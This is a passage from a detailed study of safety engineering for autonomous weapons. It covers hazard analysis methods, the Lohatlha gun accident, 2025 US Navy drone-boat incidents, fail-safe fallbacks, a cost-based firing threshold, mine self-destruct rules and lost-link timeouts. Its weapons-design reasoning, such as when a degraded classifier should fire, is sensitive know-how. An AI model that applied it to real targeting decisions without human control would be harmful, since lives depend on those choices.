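The boundary between categories 1 and 2 depends on whether there is time to intervene. In the earlier invented example, an operator needed ten seconds to take over a gun and the missile was seven seconds away. If nothing else could catch the fault, the gun's fire-control function would be in category 1. Suppose the interface designers then cut the takeover time to four seconds. The team could argue for category 2, and if the worst outcome were a critical mishap, it would no longer have to analyse the code. That argument depends on the four-second figure, so a reviewer should ask who measured it and whether the operators in the trial knew that a fault was coming.

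The faster interface would not change the checks required for a catastrophic mishap, because they are the same for categories 1 and 2. The team would have to reach category 3 to avoid analysing the code. A gun that waits for an operator's consent might qualify, but only if it also had redundant, independent safeguards for each hazardous condition. An operator's veto over a gun that otherwise fires by itself would not be enough.

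Relying on the operator also means checking the console more carefully. If a person has to notice an error on a display and press stop at once, the software behind that display can itself fall into category 2. In the standard's note on this case, the time available "does not exceed" the time the operator needs, which would leave no margin. The drafters presumably meant the reverse, and a programme would be wise to write its own version into the contract.

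If a programme omits any of the checks required for the most critical software, it must record the software's contribution to risk as High. The manager must then either pay for the missing work or prepare the case for someone senior to accept the risk.

An optional appendix provides a way to rate a defect. The rating depends on how many independent interlocks (devices that block an action unless some condition is met) remain between the defect and a catastrophic or critical outcome. The risk is High if none remains, Serious with one, Medium with two and Low with three. In the last three cases, a human action can substitute for an interlock. This gives human action generous credit, since the same standard ranks warnings and training below engineered devices.

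### Three ways to find failures

Engineers can rate a hazard only after they have identified it. They have several methods for finding hazards, which differ in where the search begins.

In failure modes and effects analysis, the team lists each component, the ways it can fail and how each failure would affect the whole system. For a ship's gun, the team might record that a worn bearing could make the radar antenna stick, so the gun can no longer detect targets in one direction. The method is good at finding single points of failure, but because the team considers failures one at a time, it can miss an accident that requires two. The Arnold complex recommends it only in combination with another technique.

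In fault tree analysis, the team writes an accident at the top of the tree, for example "gun fires at friendly aircraft", and works down to its direct causes, then to the causes of those. An "and" gate joins causes that must all occur, and an "or" gate joins causes that are each sufficient. If the causes under an "and" gate are independent, the team multiplies their probabilities. Under an "or" gate, it can add the probabilities as an approximation when they are small. The team can therefore estimate the probability of the accident, but the estimate includes only the causes that someone thought of.

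Systems-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, begins with control. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed it for accidents in which every part works as its designers specified. The team first names the losses it wants to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. It then draws who or what controls what, including the crew, and examines each command for ways it could be unsafe. For a command to hold fire, the possibilities are:

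- nobody gives the command when the gun is tracking a friendly aircraft;
- the monitor gives it while a real missile is approaching;
- the command arrives too late, after the gun has fired;
- hold fire ends before the fault has cleared, or continues long afterwards while the crew believe the gun is active.

Finally, the team looks for the circumstances that could produce each unsafe command, such as a misleading display or a delayed signal. This approach suits the Jarrett's accident better than the other two do, since no part needed to break. The Arnold complex suggests considering STPA for software and control systems.

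#### What the methods miss in a trained classifier

All three methods work poorly on a classifier that has learned from examples. A program trained on thousands of photographs to sort boats into military and civilian might label a fishing boat with a tall crane as a missile boat, even though the processor is working properly and the code runs as written.

A components list could include the row "classifier gives wrong label", but that row would not identify which boats cause the error. Splitting it further would hardly help, because the program's internal numbers are not parts with known ways of failing.

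A fault tree needs a probability that the program will label a boat wrongly. Suppose the program mislabels 2 per cent of its test photographs. That rate may not hold in winter light, or against an enemy who disguises boats. Requiring five successive video frames to agree before the gun can fire may barely reduce the risk, because the frames show the same boat from nearly the same angle, and whatever caused one error will probably cause the next. A designer who treated the frames as independent would raise 0.02 to the fifth power and get about 3 in a billion, when the true figure could be close to 2 per cent. Some analysts avoid the problem by assuming that the software always fails and asking whether the other safeguards would be enough.

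STPA describes the danger better. It would lead the team to identify the unsafe command, "fire at a civilian boat", and to ask whether the operator sees the boat itself or only the program's label. It can't predict which boats the program will mislabel, or how often. The team needs trials to find that out, using images that differ from the training set in ways that matter at sea.

The software checks have a similar gap. According to slides from NAVAIR (2021), the US Navy's aviation command, an AI system needs the right training as well as the right algorithm, unlike traditional code. Analysing the boat classifier's code would show how it processes a photograph, but not that its training set contained no fishing boats with cranes. A team that applies the Pentagon's most demanding checks to such a program should examine the training data as closely as the code.

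Checklists can help a team notice what its diagrams leave out. *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* (Stumborg, Roh and Rosen, 2021) lists 565 questions about the risks of autonomous systems, collected from hundreds of documents by supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons. It sorts them into 13 groups, including command and control, the adequacy of testing, and a mission's duration and area. Each question can become a contract requirement or an item for a commander to check before a mission. However, answering all 565 questions would not produce a probability for any of the risks.

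### What IEEE 7009 adds

The Pentagon's standard rates hazards and ranks the remedies, but has no scale for how safely a system fails. In 2024 the engineering association IEEE published IEEE 7009, a standard for the fail-safe design of autonomous and semi-autonomous systems in general. Its scope includes procedures for measuring, testing and certifying a system's ability to fail safely, on a scale from weak to strong, and instructions for improving an unsatisfactory result. The standard is voluntary, so a weapons manufacturer must follow it only if a contract or regulation cites it.

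Such a scale could distinguish between designs that get the same rating in the risk matrix. Suppose the risk of leaving the search area is rated Serious for two drones. One has a fallback with its own processor, battery and position sensor, while the other runs its fallback on its navigation computer. A reviewer should grade the separate fallback as stronger, even if neither drone has failed in testing.

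For a weapon, the team also has to decide what counts as failing safely. A gun that reliably holds fire after any fault would do well in a test of whether the fallback works, but it would not protect the crew from an incoming missile.

### Working a hazard through to a number

In this invented example, a ship's gun spends 100 hours of a deployment in automatic mode. On average, once every 1,000 hours, its tracker develops a fault that could make the gun fire at a friendly aircraft. A run-time monitor should detect the fault and hold fire, but it misses 1 fault in 50. When the monitor misses a fault, the operator fails to intervene 1 time in 10, which is at the pessimistic end of the Arnold complex's range.

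The hourly rate of unintended engagements is the fault rate times the chance of each safeguard failing:

0.001 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.000002

Over 100 hours this comes to a probability of 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000 deployments. The hazard is catastrophic and its probability is level D, so the risk is Serious and a program executive officer can accept it.

The operator's failure rate should describe how often operators fail when the monitor has missed the fault. If the console's only alarm comes from the monitor, the operator will hear no alarm in those cases, so a trial in which the alarm always sounded would greatly underestimate the rate. If operators without an alarm fail 9 times in 10, the total rises to 0.0018 per deployment, or about 1 in 560, which is level C and a High risk.

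Now restore the original figures and add a shared, or common, cause of failure like the jamming in the earlier calculation. The tracker, the monitor and the console share a power supply. In 5 per cent of tracker faults, the cause is a dip in voltage that also freezes the monitor and the operator's display. Both safeguards fail in those cases, and the other 95 per cent follow the earlier calculation:

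0.001 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02 × 0.1) = 0.0000519

That is about 0.0052 per deployment, or 1 in 193, roughly 26 times the first estimate. The risk becomes High, and the decision moves up to the component acquisition executive. Training could not bring it back to Serious, because even an operator who never made a mistake would leave a risk of 0.005. The team would have to show that the voltage dip accounts for less than about 0.8 per cent of tracker faults, or give the monitor and the console separate power.

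The calculation also depends on the unit of exposure. If probability is measured per hour instead of per deployment, both answers fall in level D, and the shared power supply does not change who signs. Under the Arnold complex's rules, a hazard's probability is "without meaning unless it is attached to a specific exposure period". The standard requires a programme to document its numerical definitions of probability, and a reviewer should check that the programme chose them before it saw the results.

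Common causes are hard to find because they often don't appear in the drawing of any one component. A team can look for anything the safeguards share, such as power, cooling, a clock, a sensor or a maintenance crew. Learned software can also share training data. If the classifier and its monitor were trained on the same photographs, both may misclassify the fishing boat with the crane, and an operator who sees only their agreed label has little reason to object. The test centre's cap at level C is a crude way to allow for undiscovered common causes. Applying it to the first calculation would have given the gun a High rating even if nobody knew about the power supply.

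### The gun at Lohatlha

On 12 October 2007 a 35 mm Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun went out of control during a live-fire exercise at the South African army's training centre at Lohatlha, in the Northern Cape, killing nine soldiers and injuring 15. The defence minister told parliament that eight guns stood 20 metres apart in a line facing north (*Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs*, Mail & Guardian, 2007). Technicians had just repaired one of them. When the crew fired it, the gun swung 90 degrees to the left, which would have pointed it along the line.

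Early reports differed on what had happened. The Mail & Guardian's *Female officer tried to stop deadly cannon* (2007) relayed a newspaper account in which the gun emptied its two 250-round magazines while an officer tried to stop it. The minister described a much shorter burst of eight shells, which reports of his account say lasted either an eighth of a second or two seconds. At either length, a person beside the gun had almost no chance of stopping it. ITWeb reported that the defence force was investigating a possible software glitch, although the force's spokesman assumed the problem was mechanical.

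The army's board of inquiry reported a mechanical cause in January 2008. On gun number 124, the connection between the traverse gearbox, which turns the gun, and a lever for selecting hand or motor drive had broken. Semono (2008) reported in *Lekota* that ten of the army's 48 guns of this type had sheared pins. A pin had also failed on a similar gun in another country, but the manufacturer had not told South Africa. Under the Pentagon's standard, teams should use mishap data and lessons from similar systems when they look for hazards, but they can do this only if the data reaches them. An inspection could have shown that the fault was not rare, since pins had sheared on 21 per cent of the guns.

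The board and the police ruled out both software and human negligence. Richard Young, the head of a South African defence technology company, disputed the finding on negligence. In *Software acquitted*, he told Engelbrecht (2008) that the evidence suggested the gun's end-stops were not in place. These would have kept the gun from turning outside its permitted arc and cut off its electrical and hydraulic power. The public could not easily judge who was right because the full findings were not available. In Politicsweb's *Release Lohatlha report*, an opposition party later complained that the report was complete but the government had not released it.

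A broken pin and missing end-stops are compatible explanations, because the pin could explain why the gun turned and the missing end-stops why it could turn so far. Neither fully explains why the gun could still fire outside its permitted arc, which depends partly on the control system. A components list would give the pin its own row and might not link it to the other failures. A fault tree would join the failures with an "and" gate, and STPA would start from the unsafe action, firing outside the permitted arc, whatever its cause.

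A designer can act on that last description without settling the dispute. A device that cuts the firing circuit whenever the barrel leaves its arc would protect the neighbouring crews from both a sheared pin and a software error. It would need to measure the direction of the barrel itself, because a sensor on the motor's side of a broken connection could still show the gun pointing north.

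## Choosing what the system does when it fails

A device that cut the firing circuit would have been a good fallback at Lohatlha, where everyone near the gun was on the same side and nobody was attacking. On a warship, the same device could block the only shot at an incoming missile. A team therefore has to choose a fallback for each hazard on its list and each situation where the fault could occur, and account for the harm the fallback itself could do.

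### Seven fallbacks

Systems usually hold fire when there is a fault in identification or tracking. The team has to block the firing circuit without relying on the faulty computer, keep the sensors running, and decide in advance whether a timer, a self-test or a person ends the hold. An attacker can get through during the hold, and holding fire has no effect on a missile that has already left the launcher.

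Handing over to manual control is a suitable fallback when the software that classifies targets fails but the sensors, motors and displays still work. It requires a trained operator at the console and enough time for them to take over. The operator takes over just after a failure and may not have been following the engagement, so the designers must also decide what the weapon does until the operator is ready. A gun's barrel, for instance, could freeze during those seconds or keep following the target.

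A boat, a ground vehicle or a hovering drone can stop, but a missile or a winged drone can't. Stopping suits a machine that has received contradictory commands or lost its position, because a stationary machine needs very little information. It is safe only if nothing is about to run into the machine, and it may leave the machine where an enemy can collect it. A boat that stops its engine will also drift 12 nautical miles in 12 hours in a one-knot current.

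A machine can withdraw to a base or holding area when its weapon or target sensors have failed but its engine and navigation still work. Withdrawal is also a common routine after a lost link. The machine needs fuel, a reliable position and a clear route. The danger is that friendly forces could mistake it for an attacker as it approaches, because it is armed and may be unable to identify itself.

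Disarming leaves the weapon intact but prevents its warhead from detonating, which suits a torpedo that has missed or a mine that is no longer needed. The mechanism should not depend on the part that has failed. A mine that becomes inert when its battery runs out meets this condition, but it still contains explosive and looks the same as a live mine to anyone who finds it later.

Self-destruction removes most of that problem and also keeps the technology from an enemy. It suits a missile that has lost its guidance, if the timer and the charge still work after the fault. But the explosion scatters fragments over whatever is below, and a false trigger destroys a working weapon, possibly close to its own crew.

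Continuing in a reduced mode suits partial failures in weapons that people depend on for protection. A ship's gun that has lost its camera could still engage contacts that fly towards the ship at missile speed, and ignore everything slower. This mode needs a self-test that accurately finds what still works. If the fault is worse than the self-test shows, the crew will trust a gun that is firing on bad data.

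Many weapons need several fallback behaviours in sequence. An armed drone that loses satellite navigation might continue using its other sensors, then head for home as its position becomes less certain, and finally disarm its warhead and come down in an empty area. Each step should need less working equipment than the one before, because the fault may still be spreading.

### The US Navy's drone boats in 2025

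Three incidents in 2025 show how stopping can go wrong. In May the US Navy tried to launch 30 drone boats that ran on Lattice, Anduril's autonomy software. The boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*, which also summarises the Journal's report, puts the number that idled at more than a dozen.

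The fallback appears to have worked as intended when the boats idled, since a boat that can't interpret its instructions should not speed off. But the drifting boats became a potential hazard to the other vessels in the exercise, and crews spent the night towing them to shore, finishing at 9 a.m. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. But four sailors warned in a follow-up report of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" if the software configuration was not corrected and checked immediately. They also accused Anduril's representatives of misguiding the military.

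Anduril replied that large integration exercises combine systems built on different assumptions, and are the right place for such problems to appear. Chomsky reports in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* that the company said it had fixed the software fault before testing resumed. That is a fair defence of testing, but it does not address the choice of fallback. Other boats can steer around one that idles in open water, but when many boats run the same software, one fault can stop them all at once, and the risk assessment for a single boat no longer applies.

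The second incident happened on 23 June in the Channel Islands Harbor in California, where a support boat was towing a drone boat out to sea. A spokesperson for the Naval Information Warfare Systems Command (NAVWAR) told DefenseScoop that the drone boat had received "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on" (*Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*). It accelerated past the support boat and capsized it. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention. NAVWAR halted the activity for a safety review, but did not answer when asked whether the command came from a person or a technical malfunction.

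Katrina Manson gives more detail in her book *Project Maven*, excerpted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled* (2026). The boat should have stayed in neutral with its autonomy off until it was well out to sea, but an operator on the dock accidentally sent a message that released the lock on autonomous mode. In that mode the boat, which ran software from the defence contractor L3Harris, had to keep 80 metres from every other object. It tried to get away from the boat towing it, presumably because the tow rope was much shorter than 80 metres. The captain had no way to take control.

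The rule of keeping clear of other vessels, which is sensible for a boat under way, made the boat dangerous under tow. The safe state was also too easy to leave, because one mistaken message from the dock could cancel it. Engineers later added a physical button to block accidental commands and made the boats display their mode prominently. L3Harris said the operator who made the mistake was not its employee.

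In July, during another test off California, a drone boat stalled. While officials tried to fix a software glitch, a second drone boat hit its starboard side, vaulted over the deck and landed back in the water, according to Reuters. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes footage of the first boat adrift and the second approaching at high speed. The boats came from rival manufacturers, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies, and DroneXL's *US Navy drone boat program faces crashes* (2025) says BlackSea's struck Saronic's.

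Reuters does not establish whether the stall was a fallback or a breakdown. Either way, the stationary boat was safe only if every other boat could detect it and steer clear. A person familiar with the June and July incidents attributed both to a mixture of software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and the added autonomy software. The Navy, Saronic and BlackSea declined to comment. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit paused a nearly $20 million contract with L3Harris, whose head of autonomous software said the company "stands behind the safety, integrity and capability" of its product.

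A stop in place therefore needs further steps. The boat could switch on lights and a radio beacon that do not depend on the failed computer, and the software on neighbouring boats could treat a silent boat as an obstacle. Support crews need a way to secure the stopped boat for towing, with an engine lock that no remote command can release.

These steps matter more now that the boats carry weapons. BlackSea's GARC, a 16-foot boat, can carry up to 1,000 pounds and took part in a first live-fire exercise in 2026, according to Defense News' *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live fire training exercise* (2026). In that year's RIMPAC exercise, the Navy used GARCs running Lattice as one-way attack craft against a retired warship, according to Sandboxx's *Navy used reconnaissance sea drones to sink 820 foot warship* (2026). If a boat like that idles among other vessels, the fallback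 has to disarm the warhead as well as stop the engine.

### Before launch, in flight and near the target

The best fallback for one weapon can change several times in a few minutes. In an invented example, an operator sends a winged drone with a warhead to attack a radar truck, and the drone's camera fails.

If the camera fails while the drone is on the launcher, the drone should block the launch. The crew lose a few minutes while they fit another one. Because a false alarm causes only this short delay, the designers can make the pre-launch checks very strict. They might relax them for an interceptor during a raid, when a blocked launch leaves a gap in the defence.

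If the camera fails ten kilometres from the target, a drone flying at 100 metres a second has 100 seconds left. It can't stop, but it can circle while it requests instructions, fly home, or come down in an area the planners chose before launch. It could also destroy itself, which is acceptable over empty desert but a poor choice over a village, so it needs a map and a reliable position to decide whether to do so.

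Near the target, the drone may no longer be able to turn away. The distance it can move sideways is half its sideways acceleration times the square of the time left. To pass 50 metres to one side of the truck, it needs an acceleration of 11 metres per second squared with three seconds to go, slightly more than gravity. With one second to go, it needs 100 metres per second squared, about ten times gravity, which is too much for most small drones. If this drone can turn at three times gravity, it has to begin at least 1.8 seconds before impact, or about 180 metres out.

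After that point, the drone can only disarm its warhead or continue. Disarming is better if the camera was the only evidence that the truck was still there, or if the failing camera might have steered the drone towards something else. Continuing may do less harm if an operator had just confirmed that the truck was parked with nobody nearby, and the drone can reach it using its other sensors. The designers have to decide which the drone will do before the flight, because nobody can make that decision in under two seconds.

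The law of war does not seem to forbid such a point of no return. McFarland, in *Minimum levels of human intervention in autonomous attacks*, notes that some inability to intervene is often tolerated in practice, since not all missiles can be guided in flight and mines may lie unsupervised for a long time. He suggests treating human intervention as a form of risk management, in which the people responsible watch for developments that make the risk of a violation too high, and respond to them. The risks he lists include "runaway failure", when a system goes wrong and nobody can intervene. On this view, a weapon that cannot be recalled for a long period needs stronger evidence before launch, because nobody can correct a mistake afterwards.

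### The firing threshold

If a faulty weapon can still shoot, the team has to compare two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability that the target is hostile, C_f the cost of hitting a friend or civilian, and C_h the cost of letting an attacker through. Firing is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_f. Holding is a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is p × C_h. Firing has the lower expected cost when p × C_h is greater than (1 − p) × C_f, which rearranges to:

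p > C_f / (C_f + C_h)

The threshold for firing depends only on how bad it is to hit a friend relative to letting an attacker through. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the weapon should fire when the probability that the target is an attacker is above 50 per cent. If hitting a friend is four times as bad, the threshold rises to 80 per cent.

The first case is a ship's gun, with C_f and C_h measured in lives. C_f is 2, for the crew of the Intruder that the Yuugiri shot down, and C_h is 37, for the deaths on the Stark. The threshold is 2/39, or about 5 per cent. In the second case, a hypothetical armed drone guarding a harbour detects a boat with eight people aboard. Other forces also protect the harbour, so an attacker that got past the drone would kill two people on average. With C_f = 8 and C_h = 2, the threshold is 80 per cent.

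Next, suppose that both weapons use the same kind of classifier and that one contact in five is hostile. When it works properly, the classifier labels 95 per cent of hostile contacts as hostile, and 2 per cent of the others. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a contact with that label really is hostile is:

p = (0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.02) = 0.92

A fault then blurs the image. The classifier now gives the hostile label to only 80 per cent of hostile contacts and to 15 per cent of the others, and p falls to 0.57.

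| State of the classifier | p for a contact labelled hostile | Ship's gun (threshold 5%) | Harbour drone (threshold 80%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 92% | Fire | Fire |
| Degraded | 57% | Fire | Hold fire |
| Off, so no label | 20% | Fire | Hold fire |

The same fault should make the drone hold fire but put the gun into a reduced mode. The formula is most useful for this kind of comparison during design, when the team can debate and change the costs.

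The result also depends heavily on how common attackers are. If only one contact in 1,000 is hostile, a hostile label from a working classifier raises p to just 4.5 per cent, and even the ship's gun should not fire. Brindel kept the Stark's gun in manual mode in a crowded gulf for a similar reason.

The expected losses also change during an engagement. When a missile is still far away, the ship's other weapons may stop it. If they would do so nine times in ten, the expected loss from holding fire falls from 37 lives to 3.7, and the threshold rises to 35 per cent. It drops back to 5 per cent once the gun is the last defence. A fault can also make the gun less accurate, which reduces the benefit of firing. If the gun stops an attacker only half the time, the team should halve C_h in the formula, and the last-defence threshold nearly doubles to about 10 per cent.

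There are good reasons not to let a weapon apply the formula unchecked. In the table, the ship's gun fires at an unlabelled contact that is four times as likely to be harmless as hostile. More troubling, the gun would also fire at contacts that its classifier had labelled friendly. A fault also makes that label less reliable, which raises p for those contacts from 1.3 to 5.6 per cent, just above the threshold.

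A minimum value of p would prevent this. If the programme forbade firing when p was below 50 per cent, the gun would still fire at contacts that the degraded classifier labelled hostile, but not at the other two kinds. The minimum would sometimes lead to deaths, and commanders would have to accept that openly. The law also limits how far anyone can accept more of one mistake to reduce the other. Attackers must do what is feasible to verify that a target is military, even if their own losses might be large.

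A team also needs a reliable value for p. Many classifiers produce a confidence score, but a score of 0.9 does not mean the label is right nine times in ten. After a fault, the score may stay high while the true probability falls. The team therefore has to measure error rates with the fault present. If it has no such measurements for a particular fault, it should choose the fallback as if the classifier provided no information.

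### Weapons that disarm themselves

A mine or torpedo has no operator to take over, so it has to become harmless by itself. Governments agreed rules on this at The Hague in 1907. The convention, in the text published by the U.S. State Department, forbids three things:

- unanchored contact mines, unless they become harmless within an hour of leaving the control of whoever laid them;
- anchored contact mines that stay dangerous after breaking loose from their moorings;
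- torpedoes that stay dangerous after missing their target.

Each rule pairs an event with a safe state, as a modern fallback specification does. Only the first rule sets a time limit, and none sets a failure rate, so a navy could not tell from the text whether a mine that disarmed itself nine times in ten would comply. Countries without compliant mines only had to convert their stocks "as soon as possible". The convention did not apply unless every country in the war had joined it.

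The historical study *1907 Hague Convention VIII* finds that, because of that last condition, the convention has never strictly applied in any war since 1907. The convention also effectively leaves out modern influence mines, which detect a ship's magnetic field or sound without contact. The study still concludes that the convention has influenced customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states generally. The convention's drafters tied the rules to the technology of their time, and anyone who now writes requirements for one kind of sensor or software takes the same risk.

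#### The figures for land mines

*Amended Protocol II* (1996), published by UNMAS, the UN's mine action service, sets numerical limits on failure rates. It is part of the UN convention under which governments now discuss autonomous weapons. The limits cover anti-personnel mines delivered by artillery or aircraft, and other anti-personnel mines outside marked and guarded areas. No more than 10 per cent of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup that deactivates it, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days.

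The protocol defines self-deactivation as the irreversible exhaustion of an essential component, such as a battery. It also provides for self-neutralisation, in which a mechanism makes the mine inoperable, though not necessarily irreversibly. For mines aimed at vehicles, the protocol requires self-destruction or self-neutralisation, with self-deactivation as a backup, only "to the extent feasible", and gives no figures. It does not cover anti-ship mines at sea.

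The required reliability of the backup follows from the two limits. Ignoring mines that self-destruct late, a mine still works after 120 days only if both mechanisms have failed. If self-destruction fails in 10 per cent of mines, then:

0.10 × (failure rate of the backup) ≤ 0.001

The backup must therefore be at least 99 per cent reliable. If self-destruction fails in only 5 per cent of mines, 98 per cent reliability is enough.

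Testers could reach the 99 per cent figure by testing the backup on ordinary mines, but as with the gun's monitor and operator, multiplying the two rates is valid only if the mechanisms fail independently. Suppose that 1 per cent of all mines hit the ground so hard that the impact disables both mechanisms but leaves the fuze working. Self-destruction still fails in 10 per cent of mines overall. The share that stays dangerous is then:

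0.01 + 0.09 × 0.01 = 0.0109

That is about 11 in 1,000, or 11 times the limit. A design that only just meets both figures would exceed the limit if it had any shared cause of failure. If the backup were 99.9 per cent reliable on its own, the limit would allow a shared defect in about 9 mines in 10,000.

Some shared causes of failure are harmless. If one battery powers both the self-destruct timer and the fuze, a battery that is dead when the mine is laid stops the mine from destroying itself but also from detonating. Designers can look for arrangements in which a common failure leads to the safe state, but they can't eliminate inert mines. Of 10,000 mines that just meet the protocol's limits, 1,000 would fail to self-destruct within 30 days and ten would still work after 120. Clearance teams would have to treat any of the 1,000 that remained as live, because they could not tell which ten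 still worked.

#### Claimed and reported dud rates

Weapons often fail more in the field than their makers claim. *Cluster Munitions* (2014), a Congressional Research Service report, says that some manufacturers claim failure rates of 2 to 5 per cent for submunitions, the small munitions that a cluster weapon releases, while clearance specialists have frequently reported 10 to 30 per cent. The report lists causes that help to explain the difference, including the submunition's age, air temperature, soft or muddy ground, trees, and damage after release. A test on hard, open ground with new munitions would miss most of these.

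The American CBU-105 was supposed to fail much less often. It is a sensor-fuzed weapon that matches Robert Work's description of a dispenser with 40 munitions. It releases ten canisters, each with four warheads called skeets, which search for vehicles by laser and infrared. A skeet that finds no target detonates at a preset time, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CBU-105 SFW*. The skeets also have electronic self-destruct and self-deactivation features. The US government claimed a failure rate below 1 per cent and called the CBU-105 the only cluster munition in its active inventory that met its requirements, according to Human Rights Watch.

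Saudi-led forces later used the weapon in Yemen. Human Rights Watch's *Yemen Saudis Using US Cluster Munitions* (2016) documents at least three attacks that left canisters with skeets still attached. Near a cement factory in Amran in February 2016, workers photographed one canister with all four skeets and two canisters with two each. These eight skeets equal the number of failures expected from 20 bombs at a failure rate of 1 per cent.

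These findings cast serious doubt on the claim but do not establish a failure rate, because Human Rights Watch has no count of the skeets that worked, and people are more likely to find and photograph failed skeets than fragments. The eight failures were also not independent. Skeets in one canister share a parachute and a release mechanism, so a single fault can leave four of them on the ground. Responding to criticism of the weapon's use near civilians, a spokesman for Textron, the manufacturer, said that the skeets were "intelligent" and made to attack armoured vehicles, and that the company could not be held liable for misuse. His response did not explain why some skeets never left their canisters.

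The definition of a failure matters here as much as the count. American export policy set the limit at 1 per cent unexploded ordnance "after arming". If a skeet arms only once it has left its canister, the eight at Amran might not have counted as failures. In 2008 the Pentagon adopted its own 1 per cent limit, to apply after 2018. A new policy in November 2017 essentially reversed it and allowed commanders to use less reliable cluster munitions in extreme situations (Congressional Research Service, *Cluster Munitions*, 2019).

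## Planning for a lost or jammed control link

Most armed drones depend on a radio or satellite link that carries commands to the drone and video and status reports back. Distance, hills, faults and enemy jamming can all cut this link. If the break lasts longer than a set time, engineers call it a lost link, and the drone follows a routine prepared in advance.

### From the last signal to the end of the flight

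The ground station sends the drone a short signal, called a heartbeat, at regular intervals, and each one restarts a timer on board. The drone should also acknowledge the heartbeats, because a link can fail in only one direction. A jammer near the drone may drown out its receiver while its transmitter still works, leaving the operator with live video but no control.

If the timer runs out, the drone declares a lost link and tries to reconnect. It might change frequency, switch from a satellite to a direct radio link or search for a different ground station. Climbing can also help, because the signals travel in nearly straight lines. For a ground antenna at sea level, the radio horizon in kilometres is about 4.1 times the square root of the drone's height in metres. That gives 41 kilometres at 100 metres and 130 kilometres at 1,000 metres. But climbing also exposes the drone to more distant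 radars and jammers.

If the drone can't reconnect, it flies a preplanned route to a holding point with clear airspace and good reception, and circles there. While it circles, the crew can repair their ground station or find another. When the waiting time ends or fuel runs low, the drone flies home and lands. If it can't reach home, it comes down in an area the planners chose for this.

The routine also needs a rule for when the link returns. The drone should discard any queued commands, report its position and mode, and wait for the operator to take over. Otherwise, an attack order sent just before the break could take effect four minutes later, after the situation has changed.

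### Setting the timeout

A timeout that is too short causes nuisance activations, in which the drone abandons its mission because of a harmless gap. Suppose a ground station sends two signals a second and one in ten fails to arrive. If the drone declares a lost link after four misses in a row, which takes two seconds, and the misses are independent, the number of false alarms per hour is:

7,200 × 0.9 × 0.1⁴ = 0.65

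Suppose a control link sends a signal every half second, each signal has an independent 10% chance of being lost, and the system raises an alarm after four misses in a row. The chance that such a run starts at any given signal is 0.9 × 0.1⁴. The 0.9 is the chance that the previous signal arrived, and including it counts each run only once. The crew would get a false alarm about once every hour and a half. If the system waited for ten misses, or five seconds, they would get one about every 1.5 million hours.

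The second figure is far too optimistic, because misses come in bursts. If the drone's wing blocks its antenna for eight seconds in every steep turn, a five-second timeout will trigger each time. The team has to measure the gaps in flight, at the distances and angles the drone will fly.

The longest safe timeout depends on how soon the drone could reach a hazard or boundary. Take a drone flying at 50 metres a second towards a border three kilometres away. A turn at 30 degrees of bank carries it about 440 metres closer to the border, so it must begin the turn within 51 seconds. If it also spends 20 seconds trying to reconnect before turning, the timeout can be at most 31 seconds. A tailwind of 15 metres a second cuts that to about 16 seconds. A team therefore has to either set one value that suits the tightest airspace and the strongest wind, or let planners change it for each flight.

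One drone can also have several timeouts, so that it holds fire almost at once but keeps flying its route for longer. Blocking new weapon releases after two seconds does little harm if the link soon comes back, but turning for home that soon could ruin the mission.

Unlike an ordinary fault, jamming lets an enemy exploit the drone's fallback behaviour. If a brief gap in the link sends the drone home, an enemy can end a six-hour mission by jamming the link for a few seconds. Having the drone circle at a holding point makes this harder, provided it can resume its mission once the operator reconnects.

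### How a contingency plan goes stale

Planners usually prepare the lost-link route before take-off, when they know the mission, the weather and the position of friendly forces. All of these can change during a flight that lasts most of a day.

Suppose a drone takes off with ten hours of fuel. If it loses its link, it is programmed to circle for two hours and then fly home, which takes one hour. Six hours into the flight, a commander sends it to watch a road farther east, three hours' flight from home. If the link drops at hour seven, the old plan would have the drone landing at hour twelve, two hours after its fuel runs out. The straight line from its new position to the first point on the old route might also cross a border or pass over a friendly air-defence battery whose crew expect no aircraft from that direction.

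The remedy is to treat the contingency plan as part of every new order. The planning software can refuse a new task until it has calculated a valid exit route, and the drone can keep the old plan until it has received and checked all of the new one. The drone should then send the new plan back for comparison. Without that step, an interruption during the upload could leave the console showing the new plan while the drone still holds the old one.

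Some conditions will change after the link is lost. A friendly unit may move under the holding point, or fog may close the home airfield. No update can reach the drone, so people on the ground have to adapt to it, and they can do this only if they know what it will do. This is a good reason to give the lost-link plan to air traffic controllers and nearby air-defence crews before take-off.

### What airworthiness standards cover

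*STANAG 4671* (2019) is the current edition of NATO's airworthiness requirements for uncrewed aircraft. NATO intended the requirements in *STANAG 4671 (DRAFT)* (2007) mainly for fixed-wing military drones with a take-off weight of 150 to 20,000 kilograms that regularly share airspace with other traffic. The first edition has separate subparts for the command and control link and the control station, with matching sections on acceptable ways to comply.

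The standard leaves out much of what makes a lost link dangerous in war. The Defence Aviation Safety Authority, Australia's military aviation regulator, notes that the standard does not cover the security of the link against deliberate interference, the security of the control station, or the carriage and release of weapons. It also does not cover flight that the crew cannot predict. A drone could therefore meet the standard with a sound routine for a broken antenna but no tested response to jamming. Attack drones that weigh a few kilograms are far below the standard's minimum weight.

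Civil guidance also anticipates a lost link. The American standards body RTCA has published DO-400, a set of procedures for civil drones whose link is interrupted for an unacceptably long time. Unmanned Airspace's *RTCA publishes new guidance for UAS* describes such an interruption as unlikely and compares the procedures with those for aircraft that lose radio contact. The American aviation regulator would still have to adopt DO-400 formally.

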